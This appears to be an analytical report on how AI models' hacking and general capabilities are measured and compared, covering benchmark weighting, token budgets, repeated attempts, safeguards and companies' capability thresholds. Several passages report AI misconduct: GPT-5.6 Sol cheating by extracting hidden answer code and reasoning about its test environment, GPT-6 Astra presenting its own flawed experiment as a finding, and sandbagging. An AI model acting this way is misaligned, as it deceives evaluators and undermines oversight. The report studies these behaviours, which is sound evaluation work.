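An average over several tests looks safer than any one of them, but it depends on how much each test counts. Suppose model A scores 80 on one test and 50 on another, while model B scores 60 and 65. If the first test gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, A leads only when

80*w* + 50(1 − *w*) > 60*w* + 65(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* > 3/7, or about 43%. With equal weights A wins by 65 to 62.5. Now split the second test into two halves of similar difficulty and count each as a separate test. The first test's weight drops to one third and B wins by 63.3 to 60, although neither model has changed a single answer.

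The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, avoids setting weights by hand. It uses an item response model, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. The formula is the S-shaped curve from the first section, applied to whole benchmarks:

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

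The statistical fit finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the known scores together. Models can be compared even if they haven't all taken the same tests. If one has taken tests X and Y and another Y and Z, their results on Y help place X and Z on a common scale. Epoch AI fixes that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% credible interval. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

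Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, so the results depend heavily on the formula being roughly right. Its main assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true but defend it as a simplification that works. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation.

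Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on a general index despite being very capable in its own field. A regulator who relied on such an index could overlook a model that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else. An index made up only of cyber benchmarks would reduce this problem but not remove it, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills.

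Dividing one benchmark in two would roughly double its influence on the index too, because the index uses each benchmark's average score. Flaws in the underlying tests, such as unrealistic tasks or errors in the answer key, also affect the index.

Small leads on the index can easily disappear. Epoch AI refits the index as results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even when nobody has tested it again. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra first with 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, a shift as large as Astra's lead.

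### Scores near the ceiling

The same formula shows why a good benchmark stops separating models once they become too strong for it. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Models at 145 and 147 on the index should score 48% and 58%, a gap of ten points. Models at 164 and 166 should score 98.0% and 98.7%. The difference in capability is the same, but the gap in scores is less than one task in 100.

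When two models both score close to 100%, their order may depend on a careless slip or a mistake in the answer key. Such mistakes seem common. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks for its October 2026 newsletter. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to grade the other four.

Harder tasks fix the problem only for a while, and they involve a tradeoff between range and precision. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard measures precisely within a narrow range of ability. Spreading the questions out covers more models but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the AI evaluator METR, reports that the capabilities it tracks are also getting harder to measure.

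### UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

UK AISI tested both companies' models on isolated hacking tasks and on simulated networks. These tests are the most useful public comparisons for the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the Anthropic model tested was the earlier Mythos Preview.

The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level isolated tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. UK AISI also uses a set of isolated tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. The method nearly stopped working for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five.

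UK AISI estimated the uncertainty by resampling the tasks and the runs 1,000 times. The upper ends of the ranges are very high for both models, because testers can't tell from tasks a model always solves where it would begin to fail. To reduce the uncertainty, testers need more long tasks and more human timings for them, since UK AISI had timed only a few experts on the longest ones. More attempts at the same six tasks wouldn't help much.

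Scores on the simulated networks were further from the maximum. Each model had ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network.

| Model | Complete takeovers | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

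The intervals are wide and are calculated from the counts alone. If the later Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, their nine successes would split at least six to three in Mythos Preview's favour about 18% of the time. The intervals also account only for chance variation between runs on this one network, and don't show how the models would compare on a different one.

The later version of Mythos Preview is as far ahead of the first version as it is of GPT-5.5. Anyone claiming that one company's model beats another's therefore has to specify which version the testers had.

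Counting completed steps shows partial progress that counting takeovers misses. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Counting only takeovers makes Opus 4.6 look incapable of the attack, even though it completed half the steps on average.

Mythos Preview also did better on the second network, Cooling Tower. The later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done so before. The results from both networks, the isolated tasks and Epoch AI's cyber index are each weak evidence, but together they make it likely that the later Mythos Preview was the stronger attacker. They don't establish by how much. Models weren't penalised for setting off alarms on either network, and UK AISI expects undefended tests like these to stop separating the strongest models.

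### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

By November 2026 the two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI also gave these two and four other models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In the October round, their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had both scored 65%.

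The percentages are shares of a checklist, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, so all six would have scored zero if Epoch AI had counted only acceptable work. The 17-point gap appears only because the graders gave partial credit.

The work tasks might reveal a difference that the index misses because they required models to gather context and exercise judgement, while most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, a mistake it could not have made on a multiple-choice test.

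But the sample is small, with only 11 tasks in the October round. If the November round had about as many, a 17-point average gap would rule out a tie at the 95% level only if the standard deviation of the gap across tasks was below about 25 points. Epoch AI also marked the work by its own standard, and another employer might have marked it differently.

A third comparison, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including cybersecurity, biology and law. That averages about 19 tasks per field, so a model's score in one field has a standard error of roughly 11 points. The overall ranking is much more reliable than any ranking for cybersecurity alone.

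Depending on the test, GPT-6.2 Astra is level with, well behind or ahead of Fable 5.2. An official could cite whichever result suited their case, but none of the three tests was designed to measure how dangerous a model is.

### Noise and real differences

Some rankings on a single leaderboard can be more certain than others. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 produced work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of them (38 projects), Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% (20) and GPT-5.5 on 6.3% (15). Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is less than one standard error, and a new set of projects could easily reverse it.

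A difference between models is more likely to be real when other testers find it again on new tasks. Anthropic's strength in software engineering meets that standard. In 2025 Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its general capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. A year later, Lee scored GPT-6 Astra two points above Fable 5.1 overall but three points below it on software engineering. Kan and colleagues, who work at a different organisation and wrote their own benchmark, also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, although it ranked first overall. A coding test and a general test can therefore rank these companies' models differently and both be right.

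To find out whether a difference between models is real, testers have to change the tasks and the marking as well as run the models again. A contaminated benchmark, a biased grader or an odd weighting of scores will favour the same model every time, so the error can look like a real difference.

Other apparent conflicts arise when models score near a benchmark's maximum, which hides differences between them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about level on older cyber benchmarks, but Epoch AI found a gap between them in exploit development. The older benchmarks are very weak evidence against that gap because they could not have shown it.

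## How much does a result depend on how the model was tested?

Changing the test setup can also change how the same models rank on the same benchmark. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published scores for its V4 Pro and five competitors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Without tools, Kimi K2.6 came fifth with 36.4%, according to a copy of DeepSeek's figures on AlphaNeural. With tools, it came first with 54.0%, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, while V4 Pro fell from fourth place to last. A regulator worried about misuse would usually want the test with tools, because an attacker will use whatever tools are available.

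### Prompts, scaffolds and reasoning effort

Prompts affect scores even on simple question-and-answer tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) ran mathematics benchmarks with a prompt from Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer. The prompt includes instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 came third of five models on one of these benchmarks with 98.6%, and a drop of that size would have put it last.

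The choice of scaffold made less difference than one might expect in an experiment METR (2026) published in February. Like UK AISI, METR measures time horizons, but at 50% reliability rather than 80%. It normally uses one of two general scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and acts again. In Triframe, the model generates several possible actions before each step, rates them and carries out the one rated highest. METR compared these scaffolds with the developers' own coding tools, running Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

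Neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better than the tool METR compared it with. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. One likely reason is that companies build Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering the user more help, even though the test had no user.

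Small technical faults can also affect a result. In the same experiment, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR found the fault by reading the records of tasks on which the coding tools had done surprisingly badly. A tester who hadn't read those records would have counted the answers as the model's failures.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it responds. CAISI runs models at or near the top setting, which makes sense if the aim is to find their best performance. But more thinking doesn't always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per step, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks.

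### Token budgets

For hacking tasks, the total token budget seems to matter more than any of these settings. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the leading models' time horizon at 80% reliability from about 2 hours to about 14. If a regulator set a capability threshold at 8 hours, the same model would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

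A low token cap reduces scores most on long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a human would need. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, with a budget under 30 million tokens. A low cap also understates the newest models' lead, because they make better use of extra tokens. UK AISI's estimated rate of progress among models released over the past year is about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

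*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a UK AISI post on earlier work with the security firm Irregular, suggests that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the post's example, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solvable only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so even an attacker with little money could afford many of them.

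How much a larger token budget helps depends on the kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. On a set of research-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points. On medical questions, a budget about 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

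UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. That can't be the whole explanation, because METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens on software tasks and its time horizon barely changed. So testers have to try several token budgets and see whether the score is still rising.

Testers also have to decide how a model may use its token budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. With the ten short runs, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On the mathematics problems it rose by only three points, and the three newest models did worse than with one long run.

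Scores also depend on whether the model gets feedback. Letting models submit more than one answer to Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and 9 points when the testers didn't. Such feedback is unrealistic for many uses of AI, but hackers often get it because they can see whether an exploit works.

### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* independent attempts is

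1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose model A succeeds in 5% of attempts and model B in 8%.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| B | 8% | 57% | 98% |

B scores higher than A in every column. But if one team gives A 50 attempts and another gives B ten, A appears far ahead, 92% to 57%. A would need only 17 attempts to score higher than B does with ten.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others, which is often untrue of real tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the mixed group. If A's 5% is an average over two equal groups of tasks, one that it solves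 10% of the time and one that it never solves, then 50 attempts raise its success rate to only about 50%, which is below B's 57% after ten.

The formula also assumes that the user can recognise a success and that failures have no consequences. On a live network, failures may alert the defender. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the British National Cyber Security Centre's view that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Suppose the defender notices one failed attempt in five and locks the attacker out. A's chance of success over 50 attempts then drops to about 21% and B's over ten attempts to about 29%, so B again has the better chance. Large numbers of attempts are a bigger worry when the attacker can work offline, for example by searching downloaded software for flaws.

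Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If model A succeeds in 5% of runs at $10 each and model B succeeds in 8% at $20 each, a success costs $200 with A and $250 with B. An attacker on a tight budget might reasonably prefer A, even though it succeeds less often.

### What successes and failures show

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but not that it can do so reliably. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a network. TechInformed points out that this showed the model could finish the attack under test conditions, not how reliably it could attack real companies.

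The success also has to be genuine. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the ReAct scaffold. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depends heavily on how it scores such attempts:

- about 11 hours if they count as failures
- 71 hours if METR leaves them out
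- more than 270 hours if they count as successes

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Someone could easily quote only the largest as proof of danger, or only the smallest as reassurance.

Failures are weaker evidence than successes. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. If a model's score is still rising with the budget when the test stops, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

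This matters a great deal for the comparison claim. Suppose testers show that the restricted model can complete at least 60% of a set of attacks and a competitor at least 50%. The competitor might still be the stronger model. To rank them, the testers need evidence that the competitor can't do much better than 50%, and no test can prove that. The best available evidence is a score that has stopped rising as the budget grows. UK AISI is trying to work out how large the budget must be before testers can rely on such a plateau, but a different scaffold might still raise the score.

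### DeepSeek's scores and the government's

Developers usually want high scores for their own models. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek models show how far a government tester's results can differ from the developer's. DeepSeek's figures showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with GPT-5. The table compares V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models it was level with in DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek's report does not include the last three benchmarks.

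| Benchmark | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Opus 4.6 (DeepSeek) | V4 Pro (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.1% | 91.3% | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 80.6% | 80.8% | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | – | – | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | – | – | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | – | – | 32% | 46% |

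The two sets of results are practically identical on the science questions. On software repairs, CAISI's scores are lower for both models, and DeepSeek's deficit grows from 0.2 to 5 points. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffold and token budget. The larger deficit could also be due to chance, since CAISI later reported a standard error of 2.8 points for V4 Pro's score.

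The big gaps, 14 to 17 points, are on the three tests DeepSeek left out. So the choice of benchmarks seems to explain more of the disagreement than the testing conditions do. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, which is a good reason to trust its selection more than DeepSeek's. Two of CAISI's benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, used tasks that were not public, so V4 Pro was less likely to have seen the answers in training.

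CAISI's test conditions may still have disadvantaged V4 Pro. CAISI ran all the models in the same ReAct scaffold on tasks that required an agent. To check for configuration errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions. That is good evidence that the model was running properly, but the science test doesn't use an agent, so it can't show whether the scaffold suited V4 Pro. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

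NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) describes an earlier round of tests, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that developers' own scores again tended to be higher, especially in software engineering. The researchers attributed this to differences in scaffolds, budgets, tools and data, and to chance.

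A government tester can have a stake in the result too. Lutnick, whose Commerce Department includes CAISI, said of the 2025 findings, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This is a reason to want the same openness from CAISI as from developers, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

### With and without safeguards

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI measured the capability of the American models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using versions without system-level safeguards such as classifiers. It measured safeguards using the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It did not undo the models' training to refuse harmful requests in either case, so the capability scores may still be somewhat low if a model declined some tasks.

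A ranking can reverse depending on whether models are tested with their safeguards disabled or as released. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% without its system-level safeguards, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. But GLM-5.2 as released didn't refuse any of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test safeguards. If a competitor's classifiers block such tasks early on, an ordinary user would get more help from GLM-5.2, even though it is less capable at hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* adds a similar caveat to its comparison of Kimi K3 with closed American models. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so the results don't apply to those models as customers use them.

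The right version to test depends on the risk. If the worry is that someone will steal the model, or that an approved customer will misuse a version with few safeguards, the relevant score is the one without safeguards. If the worry is misuse by the public, testers should start with the deployed version and measure how hard its safeguards are to get past. In the 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards altogether, so its score without safeguards is close to the capability the public can get.

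The June 2026 order covered both Mythos 5, whose cyber safeguards Anthropic had lifted, and Fable 5, which had classifiers. Capability tests without safeguards are close to real conditions for Mythos 5. For Fable 5, they show only what a user could do after getting fully past the classifiers.

Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that behaves better under test will look safer than it is, and one that holds back will look less capable. Refusals are therefore weaker evidence of safety, and failures weaker evidence of inability, but a genuine success still shows that the model can do the task.

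### What a fair comparison needs

To support the claim that one model is more dangerous than another, testers should meet at least these conditions:

- Each model gets the same token budget and number of attempts.
- The testers work equally hard to get the best out of each model.
- They test both the deployed version and a version without safeguards.
- They report the full set-up, including how they treated suspected cheating.

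Published tests often don't meet the first condition, for practical reasons. In UK AISI's early results for The Last Ones, the figures for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 are averages over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, while Opus 4.5's is an average over five runs at that length. The average numbers of completed steps can still be compared. But the number of runs matters a lot for whether a model is ever seen to complete the attack. Model B from the earlier example would succeed at least once 57% of the time in ten runs and 34% of the time in five.

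Two models that use the same number of tokens may still cost different amounts to run. On tasks that both models solved, CAISI found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. To judge what an attacker could afford, testers should also compare the models at equal cost.

The main objection to equal conditions is that they can understate the abilities of a model that needs different tools. METR's preliminary results suggest that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe, so testing both models in either one would favour one of them. A shared token limit has the same problem when one model uses more tokens to do the same work.

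This objection is right about identical software, but it doesn't rule out equal effort. METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks and fixes obvious faults. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Testers comparing two models could give each the same number of staff hours and the same practice tasks, and let them end up in different scaffolds. They should decide on the amount of effort in advance, because a team that expects one model to be dangerous may otherwise work harder on that one. It would also help to publish both models' results in a common scaffold alongside the best results for each. The objection is much weaker if both sets of results rank the models the same way, but a regulator shouldn't base a legal order on a ranking that reverses between them.

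Developers can help testers choose a good set-up, but their incentives depend on what the test is for. DeepSeek wanted V4 Pro to look capable, so CAISI could reasonably follow its recommended settings. A company facing an export ban would rather its model looked weak at hacking. Testers of that model need to try their own set-ups as well as the developer's, and they need access to more than the public product. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, so such access is feasible.

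Full reporting matters more for failures than for successes. Anthropic's replication of the Amazon report is useful evidence even though it omits the prompts and the number of attempts, because the models it tested succeeded. If Anthropic had reported that competitors' models failed, the same omissions would have made the result nearly worthless.

Two tests can disagree even when the models are run under matched conditions. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards and gave them the same budget within each test. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, a gap far too large to be chance. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%, a gap that could be chance. The first result fits Epoch AI's earlier finding about exploit development, but the two results together don't show that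 Mythos Preview was better at hacking in general.

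## Can a capability threshold replace a ranking?

A model meets a capability threshold if it can do a stated dangerous thing. Several models can meet the threshold at once, so it doesn't matter which of them is best at hacking.

A threshold can replace a ranking when the models are well past it, as CAISI's conflicting hacking results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show. Both models score well over 30% on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, so a regulator who set the threshold at 30% on both tests would not need to settle which model is better. But only Mythos Preview reaches 50% on ExploitBench, and only GPT-5.5 reaches 70% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. When models are close to the threshold, the regulator's choice of test and number can determine which company's model is restricted.

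The percentages in this example are arbitrary. Setting a useful threshold means starting from a harm and working back to the ability that would cause it. The leading developers have been writing such thresholds in voluntary safety frameworks since 2023.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and one for the automation of research. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety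 Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures.

| Threshold | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
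| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | None |
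| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | None |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Gives actors with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although cyber ability was at the centre of the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company instead manages cyber risk through safeguards and limits on access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most cyber work, and that security professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has a written cyber threshold that outsiders can hold it to, but it also limits access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit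 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber features of its Astra model to a small group of testers.

The developers judge their own models. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate.

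When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer mostly has to add safeguards. OpenAI must have strong protections in place before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. Before Google DeepMind launches a model that has reached a relevant level, it reviews a safety case, a detailed analysis showing how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers, vetting of trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft. Each framework still allows a developer to release a model that has crossed a threshold. A government that banned models for crossing one of these thresholds would be attaching a much harsher consequence to it than the developer intended.

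### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, to separate what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

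The revision partly brought ranking back. Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match them. It may still pause in other situations but hasn't promised to. Determining whether the promise applies therefore requires comparing Anthropic's model with its competitors', which a threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

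Arguments about marginal risk also require a comparison between companies. If Anthropic defends a release partly by arguing that other companies' models already impose a high level of risk, it must publish a comparison with those companies' abilities and safeguards. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report.

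### From fixed tests to safety cases

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its capability thresholds to fixed tests because its most accurate tests changed too often. In its current policy, the company says it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is low and lets the developer choose how to make it.

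OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into the company's process, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

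A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the model is safe enough, so gaps in the evidence count against release. It can also combine evidence that no single score captures, such as test results, monitoring and limits on who has access. But a regulator has no common scale for comparing two safety cases. Anthropic concedes that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and concludes that third parties should eventually judge such arguments for all frontier developers.

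### Ruling an ability out and ruling it in

An easy test and a realistic one support different conclusions, whoever judges the results. One threshold, for example, is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. That work requires, among much else, fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. If a model can't answer written questions about that, even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably can't guide a novice through the whole job, so failing the easy test is good evidence that the model is below the threshold.

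Passing it proves much less, since many models could answer such questions without being much use in a laboratory. To show that a model is above the threshold, testers need something closer to the real task, such as a trial in which some novices work with the model and others without it. But a poor trial result doesn't show that the model is below the threshold, because the novices may have been bad at using it or had too little time.

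Some invented numbers make the asymmetry clearer. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is over the line. Models over the line pass the easy test 98% of the time, and models below it 60% of the time. If this model fails, the chance that it is over the line drops to

0.2 × 0.02 / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 1%.

If the model passes the easy test, the chance that it is over the line rises only to 29%. The officials then run a realistic test, which models over the line pass half the time and models below it pass 2% of the time. A pass raises the chance from 29% to 91%, and a failure lowers it to 17%, close to where the officials started. If a model passes the easy test but has failed or not taken the realistic one, the evidence neither establishes nor rules out the ability.

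Leading models tend to move into this gap as they improve, because they start passing all the easy tests. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far made it confident that they were safe to deploy, but that it expected this to change soon.

Ruling out a capability also fails if testers don't try hard enough to elicit it. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in October 2024, in a review of its policy's first year, that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In its framework, OpenAI suggests either overcoming this with better elicitation or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability.

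The gap between test results and real-world capability is easier to close for hacking than for biology. Testers can run a real exploit against real software on their own computers and see whether it works. Nobody will let a novice make a dangerous pathogen to find out whether a model helps, so biological trials use written plans or harmless substitutes, and someone has to judge how well the results predict whether the model would help make a real pathogen.

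### How companies have acted in the gap

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It had clearly ruled out the relevant ability in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for every earlier model, but said it could no longer do so for Opus 4. In one of its trials, participants drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet. That is a large improvement, but the trial scored written plans, which are still far from an actual weapon.

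OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out in June how it would strengthen its safeguards as its models approached the High level.

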